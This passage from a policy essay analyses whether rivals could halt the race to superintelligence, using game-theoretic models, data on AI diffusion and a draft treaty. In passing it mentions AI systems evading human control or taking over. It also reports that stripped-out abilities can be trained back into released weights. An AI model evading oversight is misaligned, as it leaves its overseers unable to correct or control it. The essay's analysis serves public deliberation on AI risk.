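Several American companies build AI models of similar ability, and one that paused for a year would almost certainly lose its place. Whether countries are such close rivals is less clear. Amodei ranks China second only to the United States in AI, but several years behind in its ability to make advanced chips in quantity. Rivals might also slow down if the leader stopped, because they learn from the leader by studying its products and hiring its staff. Many models of this rivalry also simplify it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players, which it treats as a fair picture of the United States and China, but it acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be players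 too.

The large prize for being first is a forecast. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI development as increasingly like a "winner-take-all" contest, in which the first to reach key capabilities gains disproportionate rewards. Amodei worries about a "runaway advantage", in which the leader uses its AI to build the next generation and becomes very hard to catch. Nobody has yet gained such an advantage. The forecast is also hard to reconcile with the claim that rivals are close behind. If others can match a breakthrough within months, being first brings only a few months of extra profit or power, which is a poor reason to risk a disaster. Both claims can be true if a small lead suddenly becomes permanent at some threshold, which recursive self-improvement might create, but this is the least certain part of the argument.

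Governments and investors who expect a runaway advantage will act on that expectation, which may be enough to start a race even if no such advantage exists. If belief is driving the race, though, better evidence could slow them down.

No binding agreement existed as of early December 2026. The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The same month, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A few days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). In November the two presidents agreed that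 humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

The argument that we cannot stop depends on a forecast that no such agreement is possible. But *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), among other recent models, describe conditions under which self-interested rivals would hold back. It would be circular to infer from today's lack of an agreement that nobody can make one, since each government may be declining to negotiate because it expects the others to race.

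## Whether rivals would gain by stopping together

In the legend, Troy fell because its people pulled a wooden horse full of Greek soldiers through their gates. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines many cities doing this at once. Each hauls a horse towards its main square as fast as it can, because an enemy who gets one in first might use whatever is inside to outclass it. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, so the city that wins the race may only be the first to fall.

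Grace distinguishes what people are doing from what it would be in their interest to do. She compares AI developers to chess champions who play fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. The distinction matters because people who say they are in a race use that claim to justify exposing everyone else to danger. They also use it to justify not negotiating, since they assume their rivals have too much to gain from winning ever to stop. Neither justification works if going fast isn't in the developers' interest.

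The image doesn't show whether AI developers are in this position. A city that is nearly certain of treasure should hurry. Keeping the gates shut protects a city only if the soldiers in a neighbour's horse stay in the neighbour's city, but an AI that took over one country would probably not stop at the border. So a state has to weigh how likely a disaster is, how much worse than defeat it would be, and how much its own restraint would help prevent it.

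### How likely doom has to be

As Grace showed with her simple games, a high enough risk of destruction turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, gives a general formula for the point at which this happens. Count the present situation as 0, winning as a gain of *W* and doom as a loss of *D*, and let *q* be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence causes doom. If the rival has stopped, building is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. Stopping too is therefore better once

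*q* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent risk of doom is enough to cancel out the expected benefit of winning. If doom is 99 times as bad, a 1 per cent risk is enough.

The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose, because nobody can lose to a rival that has stopped, even though fear of losing is the usual reason for racing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a tweet in which Hunter Ash wrote that the winner takes all and "there is no pause button". Fear of losing can't change which game the rivals are in, but it does affect how much they need to trust each other. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the risk of doom is 20 per cent, and each side would win half the time if both built. If losing is only as bad as winning is good, a country does better by stopping whenever it thinks its rival is at least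 44 per cent likely to stop. If losing is as bad as doom, that threshold rises to 80 per cent.

A reader of the post objected that the prize could be as large as the loss, because the winner might be able to use the resources of the whole universe. The reader also objected that a powerful person who expects superintelligence to cure ageing has a private reason to hurry. The second objection is more serious, because only a few people decide whether to stop. A leader who would otherwise die within twenty years has less to lose from doom than humanity as a whole, and more to gain from speed.

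### A leader and a laggard

The post treats the rivals as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which Edward Roussel and colleagues published in May 2026, allows one state to be ahead. Their model has four quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the size of the front-runner's lead. At 0 the two states are level.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, so at *W* = 1 the winner takes all.
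- The uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck matters. When it is small, even a slight lead nearly decides the contest.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, falls on both states. Each gets −*C* if the winner loses control of what it has built.

Each state makes one choice. It can pause, which makes its AI completely safe (*s* = 1), or race, which leaves a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it wins (*s* = 0.85). If both make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability

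*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

and the laggard wins with probability 1 − *P*. A state that races while its rival pauses also gains speed. Its odds of winning rise by a factor of e^*B*, where

*B* = (1 − *s*) / σ

If σ is 0.1, *B* is 1.5 and the factor is about 4.5. For a state that is level with its rival, racing alone therefore raises the odds of winning from even to 4.5 to 1, or an 82 per cent chance.

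These are the expected payoffs to one of two equal states when the winner takes all (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1), for three values of *C*:

| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only this state races | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Only the rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma at *C* = 1 and a trust game at *C* = 3. At *C* = 10, a state does better to pause even if its rival races, because racing too would only make a disaster more likely.

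The model gives exact values of *C* at which these changes happen. The front-runner joins a mutual pause if

*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1

and pauses even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ [*sW* / (1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1

For the laggard, *P* replaces 1 − *P* in both formulas. With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are:

| Lead (Δ) | Leader joins a mutual pause | Laggard joins a mutual pause | Leader pauses even if the laggard races | Laggard pauses even if the leader races |
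|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | Always | 3.6 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

A lead makes the front-runner more willing to pause, since it will probably win anyway and has little reason to risk a disaster. It also makes the laggard less willing to join, because the laggard will probably lose if both sides pause and act carefully.

When the winner takes all, defeat counts as 0 and victory as 1, so *C* measures how much worse than defeat a disaster would be. Someone who really believed the Cold War slogan "better dead than red" would put it at 0 or below. The physicist Arthur Compton put it very high. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind by burning up the atmosphere in the first atomic test, as Katzke and Futerman (2025) recall in *The Manhattan Trap*.

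### Four worlds

Roussel and his co-authors sort the possible situations into four "worlds" by which outcomes are stable, meaning that neither state would gain if it alone changed its choice.

In the world called Preemption, the only stable outcome is a race. Two equal states are in this world when *C* is below 1.6, and they then face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. If one state leads by 0.1, Preemption lasts until *C* reaches 2.8. For most of that range, the leader would rather pause if the laggard did too, but the laggard would keep racing if the leader paused, so the leader races as well.

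In the Trust world, states play a trust game, in which a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. For equal states, this world covers every value of *C* from 1.6 to 8.9. At higher values they are in Safe Harmony, where a mutual pause is the only stable outcome and neither state needs much reassurance.

Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races, requires a lead of more than about 0.13. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and *C* is 2. The leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both raced, and it still wins 62 per cent of the time if it alone pauses, so it can be careful and remain the likely winner. By racing while the leader pauses, the laggard triples its chance of winning, from 12 to 38 per cent. This weakens the hope that a laggard would follow a responsible leader's example, but it also suggests that a leader who fears disaster may have good reason to be careful without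 waiting for an agreement.

States can hold back more easily if losing is less bad or the contest is less predictable. For equal states, lowering *W* from 1 to 0.7 halves the threshold for a mutual pause, from 1.6 to 0.8. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers that threshold by about as much. It also lowers the threshold for pausing alone from 8.9 to 2.2, because the speed a state gains by racing has less effect on who wins.

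### What a pause means in the model

The weakest part of the model is how it represents a pause. Pausing carries no risk in the model, yet one of the two states still ends up with superintelligence. This describes careful development, whereas under a moratorium neither state would win while it lasted. The paper also describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in its formulas one state always builds it, and a higher σ only moves each state's chance of winning closer to 50%.

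A real stop would change which state has to give something up. Suppose a moratorium freezes the contest, both states value that outcome at 0.5, halfway between defeat and victory, and a state that breaks the moratorium alone is sure to finish first. Breaking it is then worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which falls below 0.5 once *C* exceeds about 2.3. That threshold is the same for both states, however large the lead. A laggard that is 0.2 behind becomes easier to persuade, because its threshold falls from 3.6 to 2.3. The leader, who would always have joined in the original model, now has a lead to lose. On this version, Washington would be harder to persuade than Beijing as long as the United States is ahead.

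The 15 per cent risk is an assumption too. Roussel and his co-authors take it from surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction in these surveys is often around 5 per cent, though between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents give at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes about that bad. The surveys cover the danger of AI in general, but the model's figure is meant to be the extra danger from racing, which may be smaller. If racing adds only 5 per cent, the threshold for two equal states rises from 1.6 to 2.9, or to 6.8 if racing brings as much speed as before. Anyone who thinks extinction is a hundred times worse than defeat will want a mutual pause on any of these figures, while someone who thinks it is only twice as bad will want one on some of them.

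The paper acknowledges several other simplifications. States in its model move only once, whereas real governments can watch and respond. In a longer game, the paper predicts, states would pause until a little more safety was worth less than moving before the rival. With more than two players, there would probably be less room for a pause. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, although an American president faces an election every four years and may care more about winning it than about the country's interests over decades.

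The model also has no third option besides racing and pausing. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes one for the United States. The country would make itself better able to survive whatever happens, for example by preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win or to slow anyone down. This might make losing less frightening, which in the Roussel model lowers *W* and makes a pause more attractive, but it would do little against an AI that escaped everyone's control.

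States act on the danger they perceive, so two governments could be in the Preemption world because both underestimate it. Roussel and his co-authors think the perceived danger is rising, and point to open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and the government safety institutes that followed it. None of this measures *C*, because a government can sign a declaration about catastrophic risk and still think that losing to China would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe. Two of the paper's seven authors are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. That is a reason to look hard at the paper's assumptions, such as that a pause would be perfectly safe, but not to doubt its algebra, which anyone can check.

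### RAND's version

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American policy institute RAND, presents a simpler model, in which the word "pause" doesn't occur. Two identical countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace, and one of them is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first to do so gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, less than half, of being first. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for the harm from misuse, loss of control or a war between great powers.

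Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and otherwise in a coordination game, which here amounts to a trust game. If being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2 and *x* is 0.2, the two countries can cooperate only if *c* is more than 2.4.

Despite its title, the RAND report concludes, as Roussel and his co-authors do, that whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how the danger compares with the prize. But in RAND's model, the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once a rival has accelerated, doing the same adds no danger, so it is always the best reply and no country ever has a reason to hold back alone. Abraham and colleagues note that if the danger grew when both accelerated, the game would change and could become something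 like Safe Harmony.

The RAND researchers also consider a game that continues until AGI arrives. In each round it fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the countries earn a return on their AI work in the meantime. If a country earns *r* when both are careful and *f* when it accelerates alone, and neither can punish the other, they can both stay careful if

[(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *r* − *f*

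Suppose the prize for accelerating exceeds the cost by 1. If AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, careful work must earn 1 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is only 10 per cent, 0.11 more is enough. A longer wait for AGI therefore makes cooperation easier only if careful work earns more than accelerating. If customers and investors reward speed, a long wait makes cooperation harder, because the profits along the way come to outweigh the distant danger. Countries can still sustain an agreement by responding to cheating with permanent acceleration, provided that both earn more when both are careful than when both accelerate, and that AGI is unlikely to arrive soon.

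A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), analyzes a series of such games and finds that cooperation could become possible once the players account for accumulating risks, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

### The Manhattan Trap

Supporters of an American race to build superintelligence believe that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these beliefs are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

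A rival that expected to lose everything would have a strong motive to attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished, or to steal its results. The United States could avoid this only if China did not understand what was at stake, which would remove the reason for racing; if the project stayed secret, which is unlikely for something so large; or if China thought it might win, which would mean a race too close for anyone to be careful. A decisive advantage also requires AI to improve extremely fast, or others would catch up, and fast improvement leaves little time to learn how to control it. Even if all went well, the few people in charge of the system would have as decisive an advantage over other Americans as over China, which could end the democracy the project was meant to protect.

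Katzke and Futerman conclude that the rivals are in a trust game. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for being left behind. (Their table swaps the last two if the row player's payoff comes first.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. They therefore think checks on compliance would not have to be perfect.

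In their more realistic example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States regards being at China's mercy as just as bad as extinction, it will go ahead unless something brings the chance of China building one below 10 per cent.

In the Roussel model such a state has a *C* of 0, and if level with its rival it would race unless racing carried a risk of about 50 per cent. The two papers differ because restraint means different things in them. In Katzke and Futerman's paper it means that nobody builds superintelligence, so a state that trusts its rival has nothing to fear. In the Roussel model the rival may still win safely, so restraint gains little for a state that dreads defeat. An agreement therefore helps such a state more if it stops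 the race than if it only makes the race more careful.

Katzke and Futerman have a good reply to anyone who says that America has to race to survive, because a state that cares only about survival gains nothing by racing alone against a rival that has stopped. Their reply is weaker against someone who wants to win for other reasons. Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and a government that agrees with him has a reason to race besides survival.

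The danger of war is also open to doubt. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, Matthew Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless, though they add that the United States did risk nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. But leaders who don't believe in superintelligence enough to go to war over it probably don't fear losing control of it much either, so their disbelief makes both war and an agreement to stop less likely.

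### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Americans who oppose a slowdown usually say that China would carry on. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and actions do not clearly suggest that it wants to get there before the United States. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has studied talk of an AI race and finds the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the American government believes that story. The government itself has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some of its powerful H200 chips to China.

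Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that is consistent with this. The United States may be concentrating on the most capable models, while China is perhaps more interested in spreading AI through its economy.

Some evidence points the other way. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to work towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that the American Enterprise Institute used this plan to argue against a unilateral US moratorium. Rendall and his co-authors themselves cite an NBC News report of October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Alibaba's plan is not the Chinese government's, but American AI companies also set out to build superintelligence before their government took much interest.

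The case that China is not racing relies heavily on what outsiders can see, and a government with a secret programme would also say little in public. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be hard to hide because it would need enormous data centres. If they are right, the absence of any sign of one is some evidence that China is not racing, but it does not show that China would stop if America did. A country with no ambition to reach superintelligence first can still keep improving its models for commercial reasons until one of them is dangerous.

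If the two countries are in a trust game, American beliefs about China matter as much as Chinese intentions. If the United States wrongly believes China is racing, it will race, and Rendall and his co-authors fear that China would then feel forced to race as well. Each government would afterwards have good evidence that the other had been racing.

### What players do in strategy exercises

Researchers have used a game, Intelligence Rising, to watch people simulate a race to superintelligence, since nobody has observed two governments in a real one. Usually four teams play governments, such as those of China and the United States, and companies, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws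 on the experience of the people who ran 43 games over four years.

Players often reached international agreements, but these often came under strain. According to Katzke and Futerman, the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Without an earlier treaty protecting other states' independence, a state that was behind could see the leader's use of transformative AI as a threat to its existence and would probably feel justified in attacking.

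This is weak evidence about real governments. The players' mistakes do not harm a real country, and the designers decided in advance how dangerous AI would be and what a team could do about it. The findings also come from the impressions of the people who ran the games. But like the laboratory experiment with imaginary AI companies, the games suggest that people under pressure from a rival may not make the calculations that these models assume.

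The games also include the option to attack, which the two-choice models leave out. In the Roussel model, a laggard can only pause or race, so a leader that is far enough ahead has little to fear from it. If the laggard can also attack, a big lead is dangerous for the leader too, and the leader has more reason to offer an agreement while its rival still has something to gain from one.

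## The case that the spread of AI removes the choice

Even if the United States and China stopped together, people elsewhere would still have the published research, the models that anyone can already download, and computers that get cheaper every year. With enough time, some of them could build what the two governments had agreed not to build. People who make this argument accept that a few companies and states control AI development today, but they think that soon nobody will, because each year more people can do what only the leaders could do before.

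### Cheaper for followers, better for leaders

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace such falls to two causes. Chips perform more calculations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer calculations for the same result. In their notation,

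performance = f_a( f_h( investment ) )

where f_h converts dollars into calculations and f_a converts calculations into performance. Both improve over time.

Reaching a given level of AI performance takes less money each year, so more people can afford it (the access effect). The same money also buys a better model each year (the performance effect). Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on training and a follower spends $10 million. If algorithms need three times less compute each year and chips give 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, each dollar goes 4.2 times as far every year. The follower can then match the leader's present model in a little over three years. But the leader's money also goes further, so by then the leader is as far ahead as before. In practice, leaders have also raised their spending. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since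 2020, according to the research group Epoch AI.

Pilz and colleagues point out that leaders keep their advantage only if performance has no ceiling, but a halt would impose one. The leader would stop improving, and the follower would catch up after three years. Pilz and colleagues also hope that leaders will use their stronger models for defence, for example by finding flaws in software before weaker models can exploit them. A long halt would also remove this defensive advantage.

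### How fast the compute requirement falls

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetical steps). If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third of its level each year, it falls by a factor of 3^5, or 243, in five years. A run of about 4 × 10^23 operations can then achieve what took 10^26 when the governments signed the treaty.

The threefold rate comes from research on the years 2012 to 2023 and covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) reached about the same figure from the prices of open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates between threefold and fourfold.

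Newer estimates that include later stages of training are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an overall guess of twentyfold, with a range from 2 to 200.

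| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Basis | What takes 10^26 operations now would take, in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of both newer ranges | 3 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | Gundlach and colleagues; older research on pretraining | 4 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 10^21 |
| 20-fold | MIRI's best guess | 3 × 10^19 |

The MIRI figure comes from identifying, for each level of ability, the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measuring how fast the compute required fell. Estimates for single levels range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, which is a reason to distrust any average of them. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader suspected that two wastefully trained models had produced the result. The author removed both, which changed the estimates from 16-fold or 57-fold, depending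 on the kind of average, to 16-fold or 44-fold. The reader conceded the point but still thought the method overestimates the fall, because developers increasingly tune models to the tests, and newer models need less training compute because they use more each time someone runs them. Even so, the reader's own forecast implied a fall of about 13-fold over the following year.

It would be a mistake to assume the higher rates will hold for five years. If efficiency rose twentyfold a year for that long, a single H100, an Nvidia chip and a common yardstick in the field, could train the equivalent of a 10^26-operation model in about nine hours. Some of the gains may also depend on building larger models. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations but 26 times as efficient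 at 3 × 10^16. If so, efficiency at larger scales improves only 2.23-fold a year, and progress would slow if people stopped building bigger models. But that estimate is for 10^23 operations, and the experiment went only as far as 10^18.

Progress at the frontier may have sped up since these estimates. OpenAI has published its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. This does not directly measure gains in efficiency, because OpenAI may also have used much more compute. The forum user gw (2026) thinks, in *gw's Shortform*, that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the jump is weak evidence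 of how fast progress will be from now on.

### How far behind the followers are

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the closed models on public sale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this lag by finding the day a closed model first reached Kimi's score on an index of benchmarks. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that the closed companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

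The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Public tests may also understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public but eight to ten where they were private.

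Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the most capable models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Larger models are also becoming cheaper to use. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, one model answered hard science questions with 75 per cent accuracy for 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later, another did as well for 0.04 cents each. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

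This is the cost of using a model, not of training one, so it matters most for models that people already have. It may also overstate how much cheaper useful work has become. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that prices adjusted for quality only about halved each year, and that the price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models produce much more text to reach an answer.

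Once a company has released a model's weights, it can no longer enforce any safeguards on their use. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a test in which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology. A company does choose what to release. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced that model's ability to write working attacks on software before publishing the weights. But Moonshot could make that choice only once, and people who have the weights can try to train the ability back in.

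### What spread leaves in people's power

The spread of AI limits people's power to withdraw existing models much more than their power to refrain from building new ones. If every developer stopped today, Kimi would still be on a great many hard drives. But downloading Kimi doesn't give anyone the data centre, staff or money to build a much stronger successor. The companies that have these are still few, and each is subject to a government. A lag of three months therefore means that a halt has to include the next few companies, which would otherwise soon take the leaders' place, but it is not evidence that everyone else could do the same soon afterwards.

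An AI takeover could also happen before the technology spreads. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities, including the ability to evade human control, to appear first at the companies that spend the most. If they are right, a halt at those companies would delay the danger and give people time to prepare, even if others eventually caught up.

The distinction between old and new models is not that clean, because a downloaded model can be trained further. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base as its predecessor, and Moonshot improved it mainly through more reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model is trained on tasks and rewarded for success. This stage can add a lot of capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a gap equal to about a year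 and a half of frontier progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. So a group that broke a future halt could skip pretraining, the most expensive step, and start from the best weights anyone had released. Each new release raises that starting point.

Another reply is that followers depend on leaders. They can train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities with 3 per cent of that model's training compute. Followers also learn from leaders' work what is possible and often how to do it. The highest estimates of how fast compute requirements fall measure this kind of catching up. If the leaders stopped, followers could still catch up with existing models, but to go further they would have to find their own way, with no stronger model to learn from.

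The autumn of 2026 provided a partial test of how much Chinese companies depend on American models. American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, and for about two months Chinese companies released no flagship models. Many people took this gap as proof of dependence. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, presents as a counterexample. By Raschka's measure, it was 64 days behind at release, compared with 95 for Kimi K3. This is evidence against heavy dependence on fresh answers from American models. But Moonshot could still have used answers it collected earlier, and it could see what its rivals were achieving. Nobody has yet observed what followers do when the leading models stop improving.

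Chips are harder to copy than ideas, and a coalition could control the supply through ASML and TSMC. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research indicating that China is more exposed than the United States to a disruption of this supply. Stewart also mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. That would buy about 96,000 H100s at roughly $31,000 each. If they were all in one place and ran at half their top speed, they would complete 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

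The present controls let through enough smuggled chips to ruin a halt. But if China joined the halt, its government would have a reason to look for them. That many chips would also be hard to hide, because a data centre with 96,000 H100s draws more than 100 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes.

### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), a plan by researchers at MIRI, relies on this bottleneck. It proposes a coalition led jointly by the United States and China. It estimates that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps two years. The plan therefore seeks to include every country, using access to AI infrastructure as an inducement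 and sanctions as a threat.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ban is strict enough that it would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models and building specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

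| Measure | How the coalition would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Inspectors in monitored data centres | Better methods achieve more within the same limit |
| No more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites | Sales records, power use, intelligence, surprise inspections, whistleblowers | Small groups of chips are easy to hide |
| Tracking of new chips | Oversight of the few manufacturers | Does not cover chips already sold |
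| No research towards superintelligence | Interviews, whistleblowers, a list of approved training methods | Ideas leave few physical traces |

Inspectors can already find large data centres and count the chips inside, but finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to show whether someone is training a model or only running one. Such mechanisms are at an early stage, so inspectors would at first need continual physical access. This would still be far more verification than the Biological Weapons Convention has ever had.

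The cap of 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, is low enough to affect some downloaded models too. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly three trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. Sixteen H100s have slightly less than 1.3 terabytes of memory. Sixteen chips with more memory could hold the model, so the cap makes it harder to run but doesn't prevent it.

If anyone openly broke the rules, the coalition would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. Scher and colleagues are vague about those means, but compare them with past interventions against states that broke arms control agreements. If the violator had nuclear weapons, disrupting its project would carry the same risk of war as the attacks on data centres that Katzke and Futerman fear in a race.

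No government has the political will for such a treaty, as its drafters acknowledge, so they suggest building up to it in stages. Countries would start with transparency and confidence-building, which require little sacrifice, and accept stronger limits as concern grew. But the limits become less effective in the meantime. Training the open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 operations in 2025, five times the proposed maximum. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a developer could match it a year later with 5 × 10^23, which the treaty would permit with approval. If efficiency improves only threefold, the training run would still exceed the maximum.

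### Surveillance and restrictions on research

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would have serious drawbacks. People would go without the benefits of more capable AI, possibly for decades. The United States would give up its lead, companies and investors would lose money, and inspectors might leak secrets. Governments would also centralize control of AI infrastructure, monitor training and track researchers, and they could abuse these powers.

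They answer the last point by arguing that continuing is worse, because between one and ten people might end up in control of an obedient superintelligence. This is a good answer to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doubts that it is near will see the treaty as accepting a certain loss of liberty to prevent a speculative one, and will probably reject it.

The ban on research is the hardest part to accept, and Scher and colleagues agree that such bans are normally a bad idea. They include one because limits on compute alone would not last. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, inspectors would have to watch clusters of chips a third the size of the previous year's, until ordinary home computers were powerful enough to be dangerous. A single discovery can also bring years of progress at once. By one estimate, the transformer cut the compute needed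 by a factor of 7.2, which would normally take about two years.

So the restrictions on research are partly a substitute for inspecting everyone's hardware. They require watching far fewer people, since Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands have the necessary skills. But watching researchers intrudes on what they may think about and discuss, which is worse for each of them than a data centre inspection is for the centre's owner. The estimate also depends on people still doing the research, which AI systems are beginning to change.

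### How long a halt could hold

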